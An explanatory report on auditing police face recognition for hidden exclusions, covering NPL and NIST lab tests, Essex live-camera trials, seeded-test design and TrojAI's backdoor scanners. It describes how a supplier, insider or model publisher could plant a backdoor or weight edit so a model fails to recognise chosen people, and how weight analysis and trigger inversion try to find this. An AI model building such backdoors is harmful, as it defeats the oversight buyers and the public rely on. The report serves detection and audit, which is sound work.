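A supplier that controls the whole system has little need for a subtle backdoor. It can filter the model's output to hide anyone the model recognises, and switch the filter on for one customer and off for another. An edit to the weights must be repeated for each newly trained model, and an occasional match still gets through.

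A supplier that expects somebody to read its code has a reason to build the exclusion into the model's weights instead of a filter. A filter containing a man's record number is hard to explain away, while a model's failure to match his face looks like an ordinary error. The supplier also has a reason to use the weights if the buyer runs the model inside its own software, where the supplier can't add a filter. Better code audits are worth having, but they increase the incentive to hide exclusions in the weights.

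Someone who publishes a pretrained model may have to build the exclusion into the model itself, because they have no access to the police's watchlist or the supplier's code. They also may not know who will eventually use the model. Zehavi and colleagues considered an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds an exclusion for one face and publishes the result as an improved version. The attack works only if a supplier chooses that model and doesn't undo the change. Their edit is in the last layer, which companies retrain most often, so a supplier might erase the exclusion without knowing it was there. A small video analytics firm seems a more likely victim than a large company that trains its own face recognition models.

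An insider at the supplier falls between the two. An engineer who trains models may have no access to the customer's installation, but can alter the training data or the finished weights. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sabotaged a model's training by changing code. The report suggests that even a junior employee may have enough access to create a hidden exclusion, although the alleged sabotage didn't involve one.

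There is little evidence of real attacks through the model itself. Reese and colleagues ran their detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack. Childress and colleagues report that an automated scanner flagged about 51,700 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, for various security problems. Some contained structures that resembled architectural backdoors, but nobody had publicly shown that these could be activated.

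An auditor with limited time should start with the code, the settings and the database, because an exclusion there takes the least skill to build and leaves the most evidence. The auditor should pay more attention to the weights when the supplier can't vouch for the model's source, or when the people being sought include someone a foreign government or a wealthy criminal would pay to protect.

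## What can laboratory tests find, and what do they miss?

An auditor who can't see a model's code or weights can still run a black-box test, giving the model pictures and counting its mistakes. The best-known independent tests of face recognition come from two public laboratories, the National Physical Laboratory in Britain and NIST in the United States.

Both use the error measures in ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems. The simplest test under the standard is a technology evaluation, in which the tester runs a fixed collection of images through the software. The test involves no live subjects, so the tester can repeat it exactly or try a rival product on the same images.

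### Testing the software behind the Police National Database

British police use a Cognitec product, FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, typically starting with an image from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam or a doorbell. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an independent test of the software.

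The laboratory needed pictures of people whose identities it knew, so it used 3,914 pictures of 401 people. Most of these people came from agencies that supply film extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets. The pictures included police-style mugshots, photographs taken with the kind of phone officers carry, snapshots from ordinary cameras, and selfies.

The reference database held one mugshot of each person and nearly 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. The filler makes the task realistic because the software has to pick one face out of many similar ones. There were about 30,000 filler images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

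The laboratory measured the true positive identification rate (TPIR) by searching with the remaining 3,513 pictures, each of which had a correct match in the database. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), it searched with all 3,914 pictures but ignored each person's own mugshot, so any match above the threshold was false.

Testers have to make sure that no volunteer also appears in the filler, because correct matches would then count as errors. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's NeoFace, which used almost the same pictures. Staff checked six suspiciously high scores and removed four people from the filler who were apparently also volunteers.

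With no threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the right person second in two of the others and couldn't process the picture in the third. Staff marked the position of the eyes by hand in 28 pictures that had produced odd results. Even if all 28 would otherwise have failed, the figure would still have been about 99.1%.

The laboratory also reported both kinds of error at five match thresholds.

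| Match threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches with a right answer | False positives per 1,000 searches without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

The Home Office reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. Going by the table, that setting must be below 0.85, in the range where false positives climb quickly.

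Error rates differed between groups. The next table shows misses at a threshold of 0.90 and false positives at 0.80, the settings the laboratory used to compare groups.

| Group | Searches that missed the right person (0.90) | FPIR (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Black | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The software missed Black men most often but most often matched Black women to a stranger. An auditor who looked only at ethnicity would have seen 5.5% for Black people and overlooked the huge difference between the sexes.

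These estimates are rough. The false positive rate for Black women comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for women like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The standard error would be about half as large if their roughly 590 pictures were independent trials, but a woman who resembles somebody in the database tends to do so in picture after picture. Photographing more people therefore improves the estimate much more than taking more photographs of the same people.

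The pictures were also much better than most that detectives work with. They had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers retook blurred shots. The 99.91% figure is therefore close to a best case.

The test also covered an old version of the software. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory was right to test the version that police were using, which the Home Office has since arranged to replace. But Cognitec has completely changed the part that finds faces, so the results may not hold for the newer version. The same is true of any test, and a supplier could add a hidden exclusion in the first update after the auditor leaves.

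### NIST's evaluations

NIST tests many more products on many more faces. Its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation runs continuously, and a company may submit a new algorithm every four months (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016). One track covers one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller with a passport photo, and another covers one-to-many searches of a database.

Companies take part in NIST's face recognition tests voluntarily, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. They don't have to submit the product they sell. NIST (2020) explains that they submit prototypes from their research laboratories as compiled libraries, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. NIST connects each library to its own test software and doesn't describe how the algorithm works.

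A good NIST score is therefore better evidence of what a company can do than of what a police force has installed. Cognitec told Biometric Update that the algorithm it submitted in 2024 falls between those in versions 5.5 and 5.9 for accuracy and bias, so the score doesn't exactly describe either. A supplier that had built in a hidden exclusion could leave it out of the copy it sends to NIST. The test also doesn't cover the customer's settings, watchlist and surrounding code, where an exclusion is easiest to build.

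Britain's tests have a smaller version of this problem. Mansfield notes that NEC wrote the program that fed pictures to NeoFace, following the laboratory's specification. Nothing suggests that NEC did anything improper, but a program written only for a test may lack filters that the installed product has.

NIST's large collections let it compare groups in detail. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes a one-to-many test with about 728,000 border photographs in the database and 858,000 visa-style photographs as searches. NIST doesn't have the ethnicity of the people photographed, so it uses country of birth as a rough substitute. In one example, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, and about 19 times higher for West African women, than for eastern European women.

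Part of this gap comes from the make-up of the database, because a woman is most likely to be mistaken for another woman from the same region. The database contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, which would account for a ratio of about 3.4 if false matches rose in proportion to the number of women. Correcting for this leaves a ratio of about 60. The same correction raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50, because the database contains only 10,675 of them.

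One-to-one tests also show large gaps. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm in March 2025 wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The ratio was 358, though ratios between small groups are noisy and wrongly labelled photographs can inflate them. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic gaps remained in September 2026.

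Misses vary much less between groups in NIST's tests, but that doesn't rule out exclusions. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on picture quality. Poor lighting can make the software miss people with dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height can make it miss people who are very short or tall. These failures don't show up in tests that use good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of an algorithm that ranked first on mugshots, where it missed about one person in 500, but missed about one in 30 when the search picture came from a kiosk.

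The best algorithms now make few mistakes on the easier tests. ROC (2024), an American supplier, complained in slides from a talk that it was unclear what errors remained in NIST's benchmarks, and suggested that NIST might analyse them and share the findings with suppliers. That would also help auditors. The remaining errors probably include mislabelled and poor-quality photographs, but if a model had been made to fail on someone in the collection, those failures would be among them too.

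The programme is running again after two interruptions in 2025. NIST closed it for about a month to upgrade its computers and add new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*), then took it offline during the federal shutdown that autumn (Biometric Update, *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*). Since October 2026, newcomers have had to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one tests before entering the one-to-many track (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

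A buyer can learn little about a company from its model's high ranking. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, reported that a developer called TrueSight Laboratories rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings in September 2026, and that even the trade press called it a mystery. A government could learn from NIST that TrueSight's model was accurate, but not who had trained it or on whose faces.

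### What a test of 401 people can rule out

Cognitec's software recognised all 401 volunteers at least once. All of them appeared in the 1,080 ordinary camera snapshots, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first for every snapshot. Even if this proved that the software excludes none of the 401, an auditor would still want to know how many people elsewhere in the country it could exclude.

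Let p be the share of the population that the software excludes. If the tester picks people at random, each has a 1 − p chance of not being excluded, and the chance that none of the 401 is excluded is (1 − p)^401. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^401 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 401 ≈ 0.75%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the answer is close to 3 divided by the number of people tested. Software with a perfect score on 401 random people could still exclude 0.75% of a population of 60 million, which is about 450,000 people, as many as live in a large city.

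A supplier who wanted to hide people would probably choose only a small number. If the software excludes 50 people out of 60 million, a random sample of 401 people has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including at least one of them (401 × 50 ÷ 60,000,000).

| Whom the software excludes | Number in 60 million | Chance that a random 401 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One person in 100 | 600,000 | 98% |
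| One person in 1,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| One person in 10,000 | 6,000 | 4% |
| Fifty named people | 50 | 0.03% |
| One named person | 1 | 0.0007% |

Even these odds don't strictly apply, because the 401 people in the real test were not a random sample. About 28% of them were Black, compared with 4% of the population of England and Wales. The laboratory had good reason to include more Black people, since a random sample would have had only about 16, too few for a useful comparison. But the people somebody would pay to hide, such as spies and gangsters, are also unlikely to sign up as extras and let the police keep their photographs, so for them the odds are probably worse than one in 3,000.

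A much larger test would solve part of the problem. A tester would need about 3.5 million randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. That is possible, since NIST used images of 8.49 million people in its 2019 study of demographic effects. But the tester would also have to notice the failure. If the software ordinarily missed one person in 500, a test of 8.49 million people would produce about 17,000 ordinary misses, and a few deliberate ones would be very hard to pick out.

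A smaller test can make a deliberate miss easier to see if the tester counts failures by person. The Cognitec test had nearly nine searches with a right answer for each volunteer. If the software had excluded one volunteer, nine failures for the same face would have stood out, because there were only three other failures in the test. At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed about 285 searches anyway, so nine more would have barely changed the average. Testers should therefore also look at results without a threshold, and list anyone the software fails to recognise in several good pictures.

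Triggers are even harder to find, because whoever builds a backdoor can make its trigger as rare as they like. The laboratory let volunteers wear sunglasses and sunhats in many of the pictures, so a backdoor that responded to any sunglasses might have shown up as a cluster of misses, but one that responded only to a particular pair almost certainly would not have. Tests also miss failures under common conditions if the tester leaves those conditions out, as Mansfield did with face masks.

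Laboratory tests are good at finding failures that affect a large group or occur under a common condition included in the test pictures. A black-box test of a few hundred volunteers is very unlikely to detect an exclusion of named individuals or a backdoor with a rare trigger. It also can't show whether a failure is deliberate.

### Choosing better cases

Testers can make finding failures more likely by choosing cases deliberately. One way is to divide people into narrower groups and look for the group the system recognizes least well, but the groups quickly become small. Dividing the 401 volunteers by two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands makes 24 groups of about 17 people each. Dividing them further by whether they wear glasses and whether they have a beard or headscarf makes 96 groups of about four.

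Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of 96 groups would look different by chance even if the software treated everyone alike. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges this but decided that its comparison didn't need a correction. In a wider search, the tester could use half the people to look for groups on which the software seems to perform poorly, then check those groups on the other half.

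Software can also search for groups of pictures that the model handles badly and that nobody thought to test, a technique called slice discovery. A second model, from a different supplier, turns every test picture into an embedding. A program then looks for clusters of similar pictures on which the model under test fails unusually often. Someone looks through each cluster for a common feature, such as low sun from one side or white beards, and takes new pictures with that feature to check whether the model fails on them too. If the second model is a face recognition model, several pictures of one deliberately excluded person should form a cluster. The method finds nothing unless the model already fails on some of the test pictures, and the second model may have the same blind spots.

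Synthetic images help testers study conditions that are rare or hard to photograph. A tester can take 401 real mugshots, add the same glasses to each with image-editing software, and compare the similarity scores before and after. Because nothing else is supposed to change, a drop in the scores suggests that the glasses caused it. The same approach works for object detectors, for example to test whether they recognize a van in heavy snow or a knife half hidden under a coat.

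Editing software can change a face more than the tester intended or leave traces that no camera would produce, so the tester should confirm any failure with real photographs. Invented faces are useful for testing lighting and pose, but they can't reveal that a model excludes a real person.

The police's own database may be the best collection for testing whether a model excludes named individuals. Many people have several custody photographs, and the laboratory's filler alone had about 180,000 images of 116,000 people. A tester could check everyone who has at least two photographs by using one to search for another. Unlike a test on volunteers, this would include people someone might have a reason to hide.

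Suppose a million people each have two photographs and the software fails on one in 1,000 of them. The tester could run those 1,000 people's pictures through another company's model. If the failure comes from a wrong name on a record, the other model will probably fail too. A person whom only one model fails to recognise deserves a closer look, though an innocent explanation would still be more likely in most cases. For example, NeoFace put the right person first in every search on almost the same pictures that gave Cognitec's software its three failures.

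This check can't cover people who have never been in custody, such as most foreign agents, or anyone whose record an insider has deleted. It would also miss a backdoor that depends on a hat or sunglasses, because the police standard for custody photographs doesn't allow either.

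## What do tests in real places show?

Essex Police have used live face recognition regularly since August 2024. In a field test in Essex, their system missed about half the people it was meant to find, although the same supplier's software had done far better in other tests. The force has a contract with Digital Barriers, whose product runs on a recognition model from Corsight, an Israeli firm.

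### What the force knew when it bought the system

*Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) is the force's own review of whether the system treats people fairly. It explains that Britain had no mandatory test at the time, so each force had to ask its supplier for evidence. Corsight provided 2022 results from a test by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which its software identified 99.8% of people correctly. It also cited NIST data for a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the false match rate for Black women (0.0011) minus the rate for white women (0.0005).

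The difference of 0.0006 is small because both rates are very small. Dividing one rate by the other shows that the software wrongly matched Black women 2.2 times as often as white women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, published in May 2025, found nothing on NIST's website to support the 0.0006 figure or Corsight's claim to have the least biased algorithm. By NIST's own measure, which compares more groups, the worst-affected group had 113 times as many false matches as the least-affected group, and at least 21 algorithms had a smaller gap. Corsight's figure also came from one-to-one comparisons, whereas police compare each face with a whole watchlist.

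In an earlier version of its assessment, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the force promised a match threshold of "0.6 or above" because false positives were equally rare in all groups at that level. The figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace, which Essex doesn't use. Similarity scores have no common unit, so a threshold chosen for one product can't simply be applied to another. In practice, the force used 55 on Corsight's 100-point scale.

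In January 2025, Essex Police told Big Brother Watch that the force had not carried out or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. It had tried out the system for two days in July 2024, with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The system produced no false positives at a threshold of 45, and the force then chose the stricter setting of 55. Ashby and colleagues don't report how many of the officers the system missed.

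### Four people in Southend

The first evidence of misses came from an investigation into a false alert. On 19 October 2024, the cameras in Southend captured 39,401 faces and the software raised five alerts, one of them for the wrong person. Staff replayed the video at the police station with the same watchlist and a threshold of 40. This time the software picked out nine people, the original five and four more. The four new people looked like people on the watchlist, though staff couldn't be certain they were the same people.

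If all four were genuine, the live system had found four of at least eight wanted people. Anyone who scored below 40 still went undetected, so the true share may have been lower than half. The force concluded there were "no issues with the software". A buyer who cared about missed matches might have repeated the exercise for every deployment, since it needs only stored video and some computer time.

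### 188 actors in Chelmsford

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory also tested the software, using its own 2022 recordings of volunteers, and measured 89.3% at the same threshold.

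| Test of Corsight software | Conditions | Share of people on the list whom it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security, 2022 | Organised trial of an earlier version | 99.8% |
| National Physical Laboratory | Recorded street video, same-day photographs | 89.3% |
| Cambridge | Live cameras in Essex | 50.7% |
| Southend replay | Real watchlist, real crowd | Probably half or less |

Several differences could explain the gap between 89% and 51%. The laboratory's watchlist photographs were mugshots taken with a good camera on the same day as the video, whereas a police photograph may be years old. The laboratory also told its volunteers to walk through the cameras' view and not to look down at their phones or bunch together. It acknowledged that it was measuring accuracy on faces the system could process, and that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, deliberately or not.

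Light and location matter too. The laboratory's video came from five bright summer days, four in London and one in Cardiff, while the actors in Chelmsford walked past the cameras in February. Even among those five days, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) ranged from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus. The force also had its own cameras and settings. The laboratory ran the software on recordings, which a computer can process at its own pace, while a live system skips frames when it is overloaded.

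Nobody has established how much each factor contributed. The county's data ethics committee suggested that the force bring the two teams together to look for an explanation, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force could also test the factors by changing one thing at a time. If it had video of the actors, it could replay it on a fast computer, and any new alerts would suggest that frames had been skipped the first time. It could then replace the watchlist photographs with same-day ones and run the video again. The remaining misses would come from the cameras, the light, the way people walked or the model itself.

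Until someone does this, 50.7% is the better guide to how the system performed in Essex because it came from the force's own cameras, though it covers only one town in one month.

### Why the studies disagreed about ethnicity

Both studies found that the system recognised Black people more often than white people. In the Cambridge study, the difference was about ten percentage points and statistically significant. In the laboratory's study, the rates were 90.8% for Black people and 87.6% for white people, and the difference was not statistically significant. The laboratory calculated that if ethnicity made no difference, chance would produce differences this large about 23% of the time.

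The laboratory's standard errors allow for anything from a gap of about seven points in favour of Black people to a gap of one point the other way, so it did not show that the groups were equal. At a threshold of 40, the gap was again 3.2 points, but the differences between ethnic groups were now statistically significant because individual results varied less. Part of the gap may be unrelated to faces, since more of the Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results.

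A system's accuracy also affects how large a gap looks. When a system recognises nearly everyone, there is little room for groups to differ. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the same shift in scores that produces a 3.2-point gap near 89% accuracy would produce a gap of about seven points near 50%. The two studies' findings about the model may therefore be more consistent than they seem.

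The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers count repeated passes by the same person. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, a digest of a news report, gives the Cambridge sample as 2,251 observations, 536 of them of Black participants. If every observation were independent, a ten-point gap near 50% would be about four standard errors, which is very strong evidence. But some faces are consistently easier to recognise than others, so passes by the same person are not independent. If individual recognition rates had a standard deviation of, say, 35 points, the same gap between 45 Black people and 143 others would be less than two standard errors. The laboratory took the cautious approach and calculated a rate for each person before comparing groups.

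The Cambridge team also recorded six false matches, four of them involving Black participants. Black participants made up 24% of the observations, so they would account for four or more of six false matches by chance only about 3% of the time. The researchers called this suggestive but not conclusive. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, which summarises the two studies, understates this result when it reports that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

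Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that offenders who walked past the cameras were more likely to be identified if they were Black. The same result means the system missed a larger share of wanted white people than of wanted Black people, and a larger share of wanted women than of wanted men.

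### The pause and the repairs

The force stopped using the cameras after 26 August 2025 and has given two reasons, both of which may be true. A spokesperson told reporters that the Cambridge finding of potential bias led to the pause. Ashby and colleagues also connect the pause with three false alerts in nine days, one of which came from a tiny watchlist image that the system should have rejected.

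The changes made to reduce false alerts probably increased misses. The software now tries to recognise a face only once it is 60 pixels across in the video, up from 50, so it never checks people who stay too far from the camera. It also rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, so a wanted man is now effectively off the watchlist if the police have only one small picture of him. Both changes are reasonable, but the force should count the people they exclude.

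Corsight also changed the algorithm and told the force that it had reduced the disparity. The Cambridge figures therefore describe older software. A supplier can reduce a disparity by recognising white people more often or by recognising Black people less often, so a new test would have to measure the recognition rate for each group.

Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, about the threshold. He advised against going above 55, because the system would miss a larger number of dangerous offenders. Lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7 percentage points more of the people on the watchlist but add 0.23 points to the false alert rate. He thought this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23 figure appears to come from the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 faces. Essex's lists average about 2,000, so the increase would be about a ninetieth of that,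 or roughly one more false alert for every 39,000 faces.

Even that may be too pessimistic. In its first 76 deployments, the force recorded four false alerts among nearly 2.6 million faces, while the laboratory's results would predict about 50. One likely reason is that two-thirds of the laboratory's watchlist were Black or Asian, and so were all three volunteers who set off false alerts at this threshold. Scaling up from the force's own record suggests that a threshold of 51 would have produced about five more false alerts and about seven more correct ones over those deployments. The Cambridge team also thought that the force could safely lower the threshold, but the force kept it at 55.

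The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited the force in November 2025, after the pause began. Biometric Update reports that the audit found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live recognition. That rating covers data protection, so it doesn't show that the cameras recognise the right people. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO called on all forces to test routinely for bias.

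### No false matches in 353,000 faces

Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports results from a company announcement about the first 22 deployments. The system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, none for the wrong person, which led to 57 arrests.

This is good evidence about false alerts. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below one in 118,000 faces. But it doesn't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed. The 173 correct alerts announced could have come from a system that recognises 89.3% of them and missed about 21, or from one that recognises 50.7% and missed about 168.

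The force's checks for bias have the same weakness. It reviews alerts, police stops and arrests every quarter, and has found no disparity between groups. But people the system misses don't appear in those figures. The force also doesn't normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't work out whether a group has fewer alerts than it should.

### Cameras that watched for events at the Paris Games

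Around the 2024 Olympics, France tested software that analyses security video. A law of May 2023 allowed the software to detect eight kinds of event but forbade face recognition. An independent committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, sent an evaluation to the interior ministry, and its findings became public in January 2025.

The software did best at detecting people in forbidden areas and people or vehicles moving the wrong way. Both tasks are fairly simple once the software can follow a moving object, because an operator can draw the boundary or the permitted direction on the picture. The software detected overcrowding less consistently because it struggled to count people in very large crowds, a serious weakness since a crowd alarm matters most when a place is packed.

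Abandoned objects were even harder to detect. On the railway operator SNCF's cameras, the software raised 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff. The remaining 80 or so were presumably real objects that gave no reason for concern. In the other four categories (crowd surges, fallen people, weapons and fires), the results were weaker or there were too few incidents to judge.

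The 21 useful alerts can't show how many suspicious bags the software missed, because nobody knows how many suspicious bags there were. Waiting for real incidents works even less well for fires and weapons. A railway could instead leave 100 of its own bags around its stations and count how many trigger an alert.

The evaluation did not end the experiment. The original permission ran until 31 March 2025, and parliament voted to extend it to 2027 in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

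### The knife that a school scanner missed

Evolv, an American company, sells gates that scan people for weapons as they walk through. The gates use electromagnetic sensors rather than cameras, but software still has to distinguish weapons from items such as laptops. In November 2024, when more than 800 schools were using the scanners, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well they detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings.

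In the FTC's main example, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. The school then increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Setting a match threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the school learned how its scanner performed on each only after a student was stabbed.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making misleading claims about its scanners and allowed certain schools to cancel their contracts, but didn't establish how often the scanners miss knives. A school could have estimated this before opening day by sending staff through with knives of different sizes in bags full of books and laptops. The school would need to use the sensitivity setting it would use on an ordinary morning and count false alarms in the same session,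 because a scanner can catch every knife by stopping everyone.

### Designing a seeded test

The volunteers in a seeded test should resemble the people the police are looking for in age, sex and skin colour, and some should wear glasses, hoods or headscarves. Police officers are convenient volunteers, but they know where the camera is and may walk towards it in a way that makes them easier to recognise. Some volunteers should look at their phones or walk behind others, as people in a crowd do.

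The tester could put half the volunteers on the watchlist with a recent photograph and half with one several years old. The difference in recognition rates between the two halves would show how much old photographs matter. On another day, the tester can take everyone off the watchlist and send them past the camera again to count false alerts.

The operators shouldn't know when the test is happening, because they may watch the screen more closely if they do. The supplier shouldn't know the date, have the volunteers' pictures in advance, or be able to change the software remotely during the test. Otherwise, the supplier could improve the result by lowering the match threshold for the day. The volunteers should be on the ordinary watchlist, under invented names, because many systems allow a separate threshold for each list.

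Someone outside the unit that runs the cameras should keep the list of volunteers and record each pass. The laboratory's barcoded badges would reveal who the volunteers are, since they often showed up in the pictures of faces. A small radio tag in a pocket could record the time instead. Each volunteer also needs a card to show any officer who stops them. The tester should count passes with no alert separately from passes where an operator wrongly rejected a correct alert, because the remedies are different.

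**How many passes.** More people help more than more passes by the same people. For n people who each pass m times, the 95% margin of error on the TPIR is roughly

1.96 × √((B² + p(1 − p) ÷ m) ÷ n)

where p is the TPIR and B is how much recognition rates really vary from person to person, as a standard deviation. The laboratory's Corsight results imply that B is about 15 percentage points, which gives these margins for a system that recognises 89%:

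| Volunteers | Passes each | Total passes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

About 200 volunteers with five passes each is a sensible size for a first test. That is far more than enough to distinguish 89% from 51%, but not enough to compare small groups reliably. The passes should span several days and sites, since the laboratory's results differed by nine points between its best and worst days.

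Repeated passes also reveal people whom the system never recognises. If it recognises volunteers on 89% of passes and each pass is independent, an ordinary volunteer has about a 1 in 62,000 chance of being missed five times in a row, so anyone who is missed every time deserves investigation. Deliberate exclusions are harder to detect when the system performs poorly for everyone. If it recognises volunteers on only 50.7% of passes, about six of 200 would be missed all five times by chance, and the tester would need ten passes per volunteer for someone missed every time to stand out.

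A full test should follow every new version of the model and any major change to the cameras or settings. Between full tests, the force can run a small one at each deployment. If ten different volunteers had each walked past the cameras twice at each of Essex's 22 deployments after April 2026, the force would have had 440 known passes by the end of July. The margin of error would have been about 3.5 percentage points if the system was as accurate as in the laboratory.

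## What can be found by opening the model?

Tests with volunteers are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. White-box inspection, which examines a model's weights, structure or internal activity, could in principle find the backdoor without the trigger.

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, studied how well this kind of inspection works. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. It was designed around a customer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and never sees the training data, much like a police force buying face recognition.

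### How TrojAI ran its tests

According to Reese and colleagues, the testers built 19,264 models and planted backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, in about half of them. Research teams wrote scanners, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. Each round covered one kind of model, such as image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label, or object detectors.

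In most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published one set with the answers, so that the teams could see what clean and tampered models looked like, and withheld the other two. The teams sent their scanners to NIST, which ran them on its own machines with no network connection, so nobody could examine the withheld models by hand. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could fit its scanner to the second set by trial and error. NIST used the third set to check for this.

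The published sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to 121 in the object detection round of February 2023. Some later rounds offered only one clean model and one tampered one. A real buyer usually has even less to work with, because no supplier provides a labelled example of a model it has tampered with.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the scanner rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.

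The testers tried to use only accurate models, because a badly trained model that keeps getting one category wrong looks a lot like a model with a backdoor. This made the tests easier than real audits, but false alarms were still a major problem. Commercial models may not all be as well trained, so buyers are likely to see more false alarms.

### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights. In weight analysis, auditors look for statistical traces of that change without running the model on any images.

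The simplest version suits a classifier with a backdoor that gives every input containing the trigger the same label. Suppose a model reads traffic signs, and a sticker makes it label any sign as a speed limit sign. The model's last layer has a row of weights for each label. The speed limit row has to respond both to real speed limit signs and to any sign with the sticker, so it tends to contain unusually large positive weights. A team at the University of California San Diego added up the weights in each row and checked whether one total stood out.

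Other teams used a more general method. They took many models that they knew to be clean or tampered with and calculated summary figures for every layer. These included the average, spread and largest value of the weights, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The teams then trained a second, much simpler model to tell clean models from tampered ones using these figures, and could then use it to classify an unfamiliar model.

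Scanning is quick once the example models exist. One team's scanner took about ten minutes to check a whole round of malware-detection models, although it took 34 hours on object detectors. But the examples have to resemble the model being inspected. Another scanner, which compared individual weights, scored 0.96 in the August 2022 object detection round but 0.52, barely better than guessing, in the February 2023 round. The August round used two model designs and one set of images, while the February round was more varied.

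It also helps to have the model that the audited one started from. The teams building TrojAI's object detectors started from public models, so a scanner could subtract the public weights and examine only what had changed. A buyer of a proprietary face recognition model has no original weights to compare against. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare with each other because each one orders its internal units differently. Sorting the weights by size first partly solves this, and it raised one score from 0.54 to 0.87 on small models that read handwritten digits.

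Backdoors are even harder to detect in large models. Reese and colleagues explain that a small model needs a few conspicuous changes to hold a backdoor, whereas a large one can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes that disappear among ordinary variation. Even when weight analysis works, it gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and doesn't identify the trigger or the people affected.

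### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the traffic sign model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect some ordinary pictures of signs and choose a label, such as "speed limit".
2. Add the same small patch of random colours to every picture.
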